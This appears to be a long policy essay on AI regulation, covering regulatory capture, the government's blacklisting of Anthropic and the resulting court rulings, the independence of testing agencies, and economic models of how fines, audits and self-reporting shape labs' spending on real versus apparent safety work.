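David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks the leading labs are trying to capture regulation before it exists. On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed a federal law that would require audits and let the government block releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that such measures impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb and small companies can't, and that they make no sense for the many small custom models businesses now use.

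A fixed compliance cost does burden small companies more, but only if the law covers them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a lab that earns $20 billion and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in research spending would exempt the start-up completely, along with nearly every business that adapts a small model for its own use. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

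According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Courts are probably harder to capture than an agency, because a lab can't spend years cultivating a judge when it doesn't know who will hear its case. But liability applies after the harm is done, and a lab may be unable to pay for the worst harms.

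Some people who want much stricter regulation share part of Sacks's suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first asked everybody to slow down. A slowdown that holds every lab in its current position benefits the leading lab most.

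Anthropic has mostly replied by defending its record. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had supported well-considered regulation even when people accused it of capture for doing so. When Sacks made a similar accusation earlier, co-founder Jack Clark called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

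Neither reply deals with fixed costs. A better defence is that a lab has little to gain from giving officials the power to block its own models, particularly a lab that lost its best product for 18 days in June. Companies that want protection from competitors usually ask for measures that do less harm to their own business.

Anthropic has also written a draft bill and given it to a few congressional offices. The draft leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, explained that policymakers had wanted to see its proposals as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to its terms and to the decision to circulate it, arguing that such a draft becomes an anchor for later negotiations. Lobbyists of all kinds give Congress draft text, and members can rewrite it, but a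 short-staffed office may change only the parts it understands, leaving a lab's lawyers with a lot of influence over the definitions.

### Safeguards and warning signs

The bank studies support having a second examiner who is less attached to the company or the local economy. The two should work at the same time. Before the 1994 law, state and federal examiners oversaw state-chartered banks together, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient once they began taking turns. For AI, the second examiner could be an independent agency, or testers from an allied country who don't answer to the same politicians.

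Fairly good evidence also supports paying for enough skilled staff. State examiners were more lenient where they lacked money and expertise, and the Texas thrifts took more risk when their supervisors left. An examiner who can run a test without help depends less on the lab's explanation of the result.

The case for banning officials from later working in the industry is weaker. deHaan and colleagues warn that such a ban would probably force the SEC to pay more or make it harder to attract the best lawyers. An AI agency already has to compete with the labs' salaries. A narrower ban, such as making officials wait a year before joining a lab they have examined, would better suit a field with few employers, but these studies did not test it.

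The Silicon Valley Bank case suggests setting a time limit on warnings. If a lab had not fixed a serious problem within six months, the finding could automatically go to more senior officials and then to the public, unless someone signed a written reason for waiting. Examiners would no longer need a consensus to escalate. The limit would not help if examiners were focusing on the wrong problems.

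Capture would be easier to recognise if the regulator kept the right records. The number and age of each lab's unresolved findings would show whether the regulator was more patient with some labs than others. A list of who asked for each change to a draft rule would show whose arguments officials accepted. The most useful record might be a list, published after a delay, of the inquiries that officials closed without acting, which researchers could not see at the SEC. Meetings between officials and labs are very weak evidence of capture, and so is a lab's support for a law.

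A regulator could also copy the bank study and have two teams judge the same models separately, but this would take years because so few models are released. Suppose that over four years one team would have held back 16 of 40 models and the other eight, with four models on both lists. Even if the teams were equally strict, a difference at least that large would turn up about 8% of the time. Scoring several aspects of each model, as bank examiners do with banks, would give a clearer answer sooner. Scoring six aspects would not make the process six times faster, though, because a model that does badly on one will often do badly on the others.

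## Does discretion lead to selective and political enforcement?

Officials with wide discretion can favour some companies and punish others, depending on who has pleased or annoyed the government. This differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator goes easy on a whole industry. In August 2026 a federal judge found that the US government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. A month later, an appeals court upheld a closely related measure under a different law. Regulators of guns, telecoms and insurance have faced similar accusations.

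### Telling priorities from favouritism

No agency can pursue every violation, so uneven enforcement isn't suspicious in itself. Gujarat's pollution inspectors had a good reason to spend most of their visits on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Enforcement becomes selective when an agency chooses its targets for some other reason, such as their owners' politics.

An agency with sensible priorities should focus its inspections and penalties on the companies that pose the most danger. Researchers can compare companies of similar size with similar safety records, and check whether political donations or public criticism of the government still predict which ones are punished. They can also look at timing, since a burst of inspections the week after a chief executive attacks the government, with no new evidence of danger, is hard to explain as prioritising.

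Another test is to compare how often inspectors find serious violations. If they find them on 40 of 100 visits to companies that support the government, but on only 15 of 100 visits to its critics, they are probably visiting the critics on weaker suspicion. But this test can mislead, because if a few supporters are flagrant offenders, the supporters' overall rate will be high even when inspectors treat everyone alike.

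Selective enforcement is occasionally clear from the numbers. In the 1880s San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building, and gave officials no criteria for granting one. They refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 non-Chinese applicants. The Supreme Court held in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) that this was unconstitutional discrimination.

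There are too few frontier labs for a comparison like that, so evidence of favouritism in AI will mostly have to come from documents, the timing of decisions, and how officials treated the most similar lab.

### Gun dealers under an unchanged law

Federal law lets the ATF revoke the licence of a gun dealer who "willfully" breaks the rules, but does not say when it must do so. For years the agency revoked very few licences. In June 2021 the Biden administration announced a "zero tolerance" policy covering five violations, including skipping a required background check and falsifying records. A dealer who wilfully committed any of them would lose the licence except in extraordinary circumstances.

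| Fiscal year | Inspections (approximate) | Licences revoked | Share of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,800 | About 40 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 6,600 | 27 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 7,000 | About 90 | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 8,700 | More than 150 | Nearly 2% |

The share of inspections that ended in revocation more than quadrupled in two years. Dealers are unlikely to have become that much worse so quickly, so most of the rise probably came from the policy.

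Zero tolerance reduced the discretion of individual inspectors, who could less easily forgive a dealer they liked. But the administration could still change the policy without asking Congress. In April 2025 the Trump administration repealed it, arguing that it had punished dealers for minor paperwork mistakes. A dealer could therefore lose its licence for a wilful violation in 2023 but get only a warning for the same violation in 2019 or late 2025.

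Each administration had a view about how strictly to treat dealers in general, which isn't favouritism. Showing favouritism would require evidence that inspectors spared well-connected dealers who had committed the same violations as others in the same year, and yearly totals can't provide that. The totals do show that precise duties offer limited certainty when the penalty depends on who won the last election. A lab deciding whether to build an expensive system for logging its internal model use would have to guess how seriously the next administration would take a missing log.

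### Permits to carry a gun

Before 2022, six states and Washington, D.C. let officials refuse a handgun carry permit even to someone who had passed every check. New York required "proper cause", which its courts took to mean a special need for self-protection that most people did not have. Robert Nash asked for an unrestricted permit after a string of robberies in his neighbourhood, and an official turned him down.

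Much of the evidence about who benefited from discretion in gun licensing comes from scandals. In 2016 federal prosecutors charged a man with bribing officers in New York City's gun licensing office. He had boasted of obtaining about 150 licences. In 2017 California's state auditor found that the Los Angeles sheriff's department had issued permits without the proof of need its own policy required. In 2022 a civil jury found that the sheriff of Santa Clara County, California, had committed misconduct, including favouring donors and VIPs for permits.

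Refusals are less well documented. The best-known refused applicant was Martin Luther King, who applied in Alabama in 1956 after his house was bombed. These cases show that officials could abuse their discretion, but not how often they did. Even complete data on refusals would omit people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down New York's requirement by six votes to three. The Court relied on the history of the right to bear arms, not on evidence of favouritism, and it had no factual record of how officials had used their power. States may still require permits if they use definite criteria, such as a background check or a training course.

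New York dropped its "proper cause" requirement but kept one of "good moral character", so officials still have some discretion. A legislature can easily remove one vague test and leave another in the same statute.

### Mergers and news coverage at the FCC

When a merger transfers broadcasting or wireless licences, the FCC has to decide whether it serves the "public interest", a term Congress has never defined exactly. In 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, used this power to win concessions that had little to do with competition.

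The FCC approved Verizon's $20 billion purchase of Frontier, a broadband company, a day after Verizon promised to end its diversity programmes. Skydance made a similar promise before the FCC allowed it to buy Paramount, which owns CBS. It also agreed to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias in CBS's news. Three weeks before that approval, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over the editing of a CBS interview.

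The FCC also has an old policy against deliberate "news distortion". Just before Trump took office in January 2025, the outgoing chairwoman dismissed four complaints against television stations, one each involving ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox. Within days, Carr revived all of them except the one involving Fox. The complaints raised different issues, so the comparison is imperfect, but a company trying to predict the FCC's decisions would have noticed the pattern.

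That September, Carr said that broadcasters could deal with remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which needed FCC approval to buy another station owner, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it for almost a week. In January 2026 FCC staff warned talk shows not to assume they were exempt from the law that gives rival candidates equal airtime.

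Carr's defenders can reply that broadcasters use public airwaves and have always owed something in return. Democratic chairmen extracted concessions too. Comcast won approval to buy NBCUniversal in 2011 after promising, among other things, cheap internet access for poor families. A vague test lets whichever party controls the agency obtain concessions it might not be able to impose by rule. Pressing companies over news coverage is harder to defend than pressing them for cheap broadband, because federal law forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts.

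Companies rarely challenge such deals in court, because they have formally agreed to them. But they do challenge fines. In 2024 the FCC fined AT&T $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial, citing *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose penalties for fraud without one. One federal appeals court agreed with AT&T in 2025. Another ruled against Verizon, reasoning that a carrier could refuse to pay and get a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The conflict reached the Supreme Court in 2026.

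A jury makes it harder for an agency to fine a company out of spite, because the jurors have to agree that the company broke the law. But a jury would not have helped Verizon when it wanted its merger approved, and an AI lab waiting for permission to release a model would be in much the same position.

### The regulator and the gun group

An official can also pressure a group through the companies it depends on. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, the main American gun-rights group, accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of doing this after a school shooting in 2018. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

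Some of the insurance sold through the NRA was illegal in New York, and several companies admitted violations and paid fines. Vullo therefore had a legitimate reason to investigate. If the NRA's account is right, the abuse was her offer to overlook other violations if companies dropped the NRA, whose views she opposed.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that the NRA's allegations described a violation of free speech, but it didn't decide whether they were true. The case went back to a federal appeals court, which dismissed the claim against Vullo in July 2025 on the ground that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for her to know she was breaking it. The NRA won no damages from her after seven years of litigation. An official who did the same today would have a weaker defence, because the Supreme Court's ruling made the law clearer.

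### The blacklisting of Anthropic

Two years after *Vullo*, Anthropic relied on the same constitutional protection against the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses.

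Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

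Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defence.

The Pentagon then applied the label under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) is the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the second statute.

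| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk, under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early request to block the measure | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
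| Chance to respond | Came too late | Was fair |

Lin found direct evidence of retaliation in the government's words. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology. The Pentagon's only written risk analysis was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the announcement. In it, Michael cited Anthropic's hostility in the press as one reason the risk had become unacceptable. Yet two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

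The government also stopped defending the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had given uncontested evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, so the remaining difference was that officials didn't trust Anthropic.

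The statute also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures. He stated that none were reasonably available, but Lin found no evidence that anyone had examined the alternatives. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors.

Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns about the measures. In a brief that Lin cites, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would also discourage open debate about the dangers of AI.

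Anthropic told officials what it thought its model could not do safely, and the dispute that followed put billions of dollars at risk. Another lab with similar doubts might keep them to itself. Case-by-case oversight depends heavily on labs volunteering that kind of information.

### The national-security argument

The government had a serious argument that a military that builds software into its operations needs to know the software will work when a commander uses it, and that a supplier that can decide which operations are acceptable has some control over them. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation.

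A declaration that Lin describes contains a more worrying example. In it, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, an officer responding to a missile attack might have needed a company's permission to use a tool already installed on the military's own systems. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. It is undisputed that the policy was only a contractual limit, which Anthropic could not enforce technically.

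The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. Judges Katsas and Rao stressed at the hearing in May that AI models are unpredictable and hard to inspect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the decision "a spectacular overreach".

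These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, and probably to keep it out of systems that contractors build for the military. But the Pentagon didn't need a blacklist to stop buying Claude directly. The law blog Notice & Comment observes that the department used a rarely invoked statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The Pentagon argued in the California case that its ordinary powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, though Michael's memo had not mentioned this.

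National security is a much weaker reason for telling the Federal Housing Finance Agency to stop using Claude, or for forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use it for payroll. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for these broader measures. The two rulings conflict on the government's motive, but much of the rest can be reconciled. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, under a statute with a broader definition of risk, and did not endorse a boycott of the company.

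Both rulings could still be overturned. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The company argues that American firms otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

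Other companies are following the case because the D.C. Circuit's reading could apply to them. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. Londono argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

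None of this proves that officials had a political motive when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export-control letter in June. Commerce was a different department, gave a different reason, and acted after a specific report of a weakness. But a company that has already suffered retaliation from one part of a government will naturally suspect the next part that acts against it, and the letter contained very little that Anthropic could use to check whether such a suspicion was justified.

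### Who the testers answer to

Political influence can also reach the people who test the models, before any decision is made. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, says that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

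There are harmless explanations. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official told The Information about coordination problems, and several offices had indeed been involved in that summer's releases. Supporters also think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, both of which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months.

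Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, though nobody has shown that this has happened. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. If a tester told the White House that one lab's model was dangerous and another's was not, outsiders could no longer compare the reports to check whether the evidence justified the difference.

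### Whether courts act in time

Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after the president's order. That is fast for a case of this size, but it would have been slow for a model release. Fable was offline for 18 days in June and July. If Anthropic had sued on the night the export letter arrived, and a judge had moved as quickly as Lin, Fable would have returned only about a day earlier than it did. If Anthropic had taken ten days to prepare its lawsuit, as it did in the Pentagon case, the injunction would have come more than a week after Fable was back.

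A quick injunction is also far from certain. The D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic one after 30 days. MeriTalk reported that the split left the company shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies while the cases continued. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during a war. A government that had blocked a model because of its hacking abilities would make a similar argument, and many judges would hesitate to lift the block while they were still learning what the model could do.

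Court rulings may help more by deterring future officials than by protecting the company already targeted. Lin's ruling came six months after the blacklisting, but government lawyers can now cite it when a minister wants to punish a critic. This deterrent is probably limited. Hegseth and Trump made Lin's job easier by announcing their reasons on social media, whereas an official who quietly delayed a licence and blamed a staff shortage would leave much less evidence.

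Judges also need a decision to review, and there may be none if a company gives in early. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and Verizon volunteered to end its diversity programmes. Either company could have refused and waited to see what officials did. But a lab that releases several models a year must deal with the same officials again within months, so it may prefer to give in even if it has a strong case.

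### Whether precise rules would have helped

Precise rules would have helped most with gun permits. An official who must issue a permit to anyone who passes a background check and a training course has much less to sell to a donor. Precise rules would probably have helped with mergers too, if Congress had replaced the public-interest test with a list of competition criteria and a deadline. The FCC could then have refused Verizon's merger only for a listed reason.

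Definite rules would not have stopped what the NRA accused Vullo of doing. The insurers had broken such rules, which gave her something to threaten them with. A long rulebook can make this kind of pressure easier, because almost every large company will have violated something. Protection against it has to come from limits on enforcement, such as a published schedule of penalties or a duty to explain why similar violations led to different results. The ATF's zero-tolerance policy was such a limit, but it lasted less than four years because the executive branch could repeal it on its own.

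The Pentagon case falls somewhere in between. The statute Lin applied limited the risk to sabotage or subversion by an adversary and required Hegseth to consider milder measures. Those requirements did not stop Hegseth, but they gave Lin specific failures to identify. The wording may also have mattered a good deal, because the statute Lin applied required the government to treat an American supplier as a potential "adversary", while under the other statute the risk could come from "any person".

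Suppose Congress required officials to license every model that scored 30 or less on the government's hacking test. Officials would then find it much harder to hold back a critic's model that scored 25. They could still cancel the lab's government contracts, restrict its exports or send inspectors every week, since the licensing rule would not limit those powers. The rule would also protect labs only if the scoring was honest. If the test was classified and the testers reported to the White House, a lab whose model was given a 31 would need a second tester, or at least the full test records, to convince a judge that the true score was 28.

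## What makes a lab invest in safety and not only in its appearance?

Honest scoring would protect a lab from a hostile official, but it wouldn't necessarily make the lab's models safer. If an extra piece of safety work wouldn't change whether officials approve a model, regulation gives a lab that mainly wants to make money no reason to do it.

A short formula captures this:

Gain from one more unit of safety work = (p₀ − p₁) × K

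Here p₀ is the chance of a bad regulatory outcome, such as a fine or a blocked release, if the lab doesn't do the work, p₁ is the chance if it does, and K is what the bad outcome would cost the lab. The lab does the work if the expected gain, (p₀ − p₁)K, plus any private benefit b, is greater than the work's cost, c. The private benefit might come from customers who prefer a safer model, or from accidents the lab avoids in its own offices.

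A large fine gives a lab a financial reason to do safety work only if the work makes the fine less likely. If a lab has a 10% chance of a $1 billion fine whether or not it does the work, the work saves it nothing. The same reasoning applies to work that only makes a lab look careful, so a lab will tend to choose whichever kind reduces the chance of a fine more cheaply.

### One lab under three laws

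Suppose a bad outcome would cost a lab $300 million, the equivalent of 30 days without a new model that earns $10 million a day. The lab can spend $20 million on retraining the model to refuse every kind of help with break-ins. This would cut the chance of a $10 billion attack from 2% to 1%, so it is worth $100 million to the public. The lab can also spend $2 million on its appearance, instead of the retraining or as well as it. (All the figures are invented, and b is zero to begin with.)

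Under a test-score rule, the $2 million pays for training the model to fail the kinds of problem in the government's hacking test. This training reduces the model's chance of scoring over the limit from 60% to 10%. Retraining the model properly as well would reduce it to 5%.

Under a duty of reasonable care, the $2 million buys an impressive file of policies and reports. The regulator closely examines only one release in ten. When it does, it has a 70% chance of finding the lab careless if the lab has done nothing, 40% if the lab has the file, and 10% if the lab has also retrained the model.

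Under case-by-case discretion, the lab spends the $2 million on lobbyists. The official decides three cases in ten on safety grounds and seven on political grounds, and the lab starts with a 50% chance of refusal in both. Lobbying lowers that chance to 30% in the political cases, and real safety work lowers it to 30% in the safety cases, so lobbying prevents more refusals.

| | Test-score rule | Reasonable care | Official's decision |
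|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad outcome with no work | 60% | 7% | 50% |
| With appearance work | 10% | 4% | 36% |
| With appearance work and real work | 5% | 1% | 30% |
| Gain from appearance work (cost $2m) | $150m | $9m | $42m |
| Further gain from real work (cost $20m) | $15m | $9m | $18m |

In all three cases, the lab profits from work that only makes it look safe and would lose money on real safety work, even though that work is worth five times as much to the public as it costs.

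The lab has a different reason under each regime for not doing real safety work. Under the test-score rule, real work on its own would cut the chance of failing from 60% to 20% and save the lab $120 million, but training to the test removes most of that incentive. Under the duty of care, the regulator checks too rarely for real work to pay, even without the file. Under discretion, safety decides too few of the cases for real work to pay, though lobbying doesn't reduce the gain from it.

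Each law therefore needs a different fix. If the government used hidden test problems, training to the test might lower the chance of failure only from 60% to 50%, while real safety work lowered it to 15%. The lab would then gain $105 million by doing the real work. The duty of care would work if the regulator looked closely at more than about 22% of releases, and discretion would work if the official decided more than a third of cases on safety grounds.

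Raising the penalty is a cruder fix, because it would also make the file of reports more valuable. Under the duty of care, the real work would be worthwhile for the lab if a finding of carelessness cost it more than about $670 million. A private benefit could also make the real work worthwhile. If customers paid $12 million more for a properly retrained model, the lab would do the work under all three laws.

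Any of these laws could succeed with slightly different numbers, so the example can't show which is best. In the example, real safety work and the appearance of it are also easy to tell apart, but even a lab's own staff may not always find this easy.

### Effort moves to what gets measured

Many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and know that their staff would respond strongly to bonuses. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation. Most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for the part that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, scores may rise while teachers spend less time on curiosity or creative thinking. If the neglected part matters enough, the employer does better with a weak bonus or none.

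Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, of whom 40 work on the kinds of hacking in the government's test and 60 look for dangers nobody has thought of. If the government doubles the penalty for a high score, the lab might move 30 of the 60 to work on hacking. The model's score would fall, but the model could still become more dangerous overall. The German banks' risk estimates went wrong in a similar way, because only some of the numbers determined how much capital a bank needed.

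This harm depends on work on the test taking researchers away from work on other dangers. A lab could avoid it by hiring 30 new researchers for the test, but experienced safety researchers are scarce. The harm would also be smaller if work on the test taught researchers something about those other dangers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also implies that an employer can divide up jobs so that people whose work is all easy to measure get strong rewards, while others do the hard-to-measure work on fixed pay. A lab could have one team work on the official test and another, with a protected budget, work on unforeseen dangers. A regulator could require the second team but would have trouble checking whether the lab had put its best people on it.

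### Too little care and too much

A vague duty can lead companies to take too much care or too little. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models a company that chooses how much risk to take without knowing exactly how much a court will allow. If the court finds the risk excessive, the company pays for all the harm it was expected to cause.

Suppose the company is already taking the amount of risk that is best for society as a whole. Its incentive to take slightly more is:

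(1 − F) × H′ − F′ × H

F is the chance the court will hold the company liable, and H is the expected harm. H′ is the extra harm from one more unit of risk, and F′ is how much that unit raises the chance of liability. The first half of the formula reflects the chance of escaping liability, since the company ignores harm it won't have to pay for. The second half reflects the company's fear of being held liable for the whole harm. The company takes too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative.

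Two invented courts show the difference:

| | Court that barely notices extra risk | Court that notices it easily |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of liability (F) | 40% | 40% |
| Expected harm (H) | $100m | $100m |
| Extra harm from one more unit of risk (H′) | $20m | $20m |
| Extra chance of liability (F′) | 5 points | 20 points |
| Incentive to take more risk | $12m − $5m = $7m | $12m − $20m = −$8m |
| Result | Too little care | Too much care |

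Economists traditionally advised governments to set the penalty by dividing the harm by the chance of punishment, so a company with a 40% chance of liability would pay 2.5 times the harm if it lost. Calfee and Craswell show that this formula is often wrong when the company can lower its chance of liability by being more careful. With these numbers, the best multiplier would be about 1.5 for the first court and 0.7 for the second. A legislature that used 2.5 for both courts would make companies too cautious.

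They also show that companies can still take too much care when a court is equally likely to err in either direction. But if companies pay only for the harm above what the standard allows, they no longer fear crossing the line, and only the tendency to take too little care remains.

The model fits AI labs imperfectly. No lab could pay for the worst harms it might cause, so its fear of liability stops growing roughly once the damages would bankrupt it. The model also assumes that care is real, but a lab unsure of its duty may respond by producing more paperwork, particularly if it expects a judge to understand the paperwork better than the AI system.

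Companies dislike some kinds of uncertainty even when they are indifferent to risk. According to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), uncertainty about the law or the facts costs companies money when regulators are more likely to act on larger violations. A lab that asks for clearer rules may therefore want to know what it has to do, and its request is weak evidence that it is looking for loopholes.

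### A discount for owning up

Regulators often have to rely on a lab to report what went wrong inside it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a lower penalty for companies that report themselves can improve enforcement. Regulators save the cost of finding those companies, and the companies face a smaller, certain penalty instead of the risk of a large one.

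Suppose a lab that breaks a safety rule has a 10% chance of paying a $300 million fine, so its expected fine is $30 million. If the government charges labs $29 million when they report themselves, a lab that has broken the rule will prefer to come forward. Breaking the rule is still almost as expensive as before, so the discount barely weakens the deterrent. A complete amnesty would also produce reports, but it would remove the reason to obey the rule.

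The discount on the fine has to make up for everything the lab loses by reporting. If officials respond by suspending the model for 18 days, as they did with Fable, the report costs the lab $180 million on top of the reduced fine, and the lab would do better to keep quiet. Officials still need the power to stop a dangerous model, but they could make reporting more attractive by promising to limit any suspension to the danger reported and to lift it once independent testers had confirmed the repair.

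A lab can't report a problem it has never looked for, so a law that rewards reporting also has to penalise labs that avoid looking. Otherwise, managers may decide they are better off not knowing.

### Who chooses the auditor

Outside auditors could check a lab's claims about itself, so that the lab gains less from only appearing safe. But an auditor that depends on the lab for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

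The team that tested extra inspections in Gujarat ran an experiment on this problem at the same time. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit annual pollution audits. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then around $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

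The researchers picked about half the plants at random, assigned each of them a random auditor, and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They often chose numbers that would pass without looking suspicious, as the readings for fine dust from boilers show:

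| Dust readings at plants under the ordinary system | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants that didn't choose and pay them, so the improvement can't have come only from better firms joining the scheme.

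Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up most because they had much more to fear from an honest audit. The regulator rarely did anything drastic about a plant slightly over the limit, but it threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

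The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers changed several things at once. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the common fund. A few extremely dirty plants also account for part of the average fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

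Labs that hire an external auditor to meet the White House's December deadline will choose and pay the auditor themselves, as the Gujarat plants did. A government could instead collect a fee from every lab, let an independent body assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Repeating a test should be easier for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a lab can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas smoke disperses before a second team can measure it.

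Much of an AI audit can't be repeated so mechanically, though. Two good auditors may disagree about whether a lab's monitoring is adequate, and a bonus for matching the second team could teach them to give the conventional answer. Few qualified auditors are also available to assign, and each would need months to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complicated fields like financial auditing, and longer assignments would probably suit AI too.

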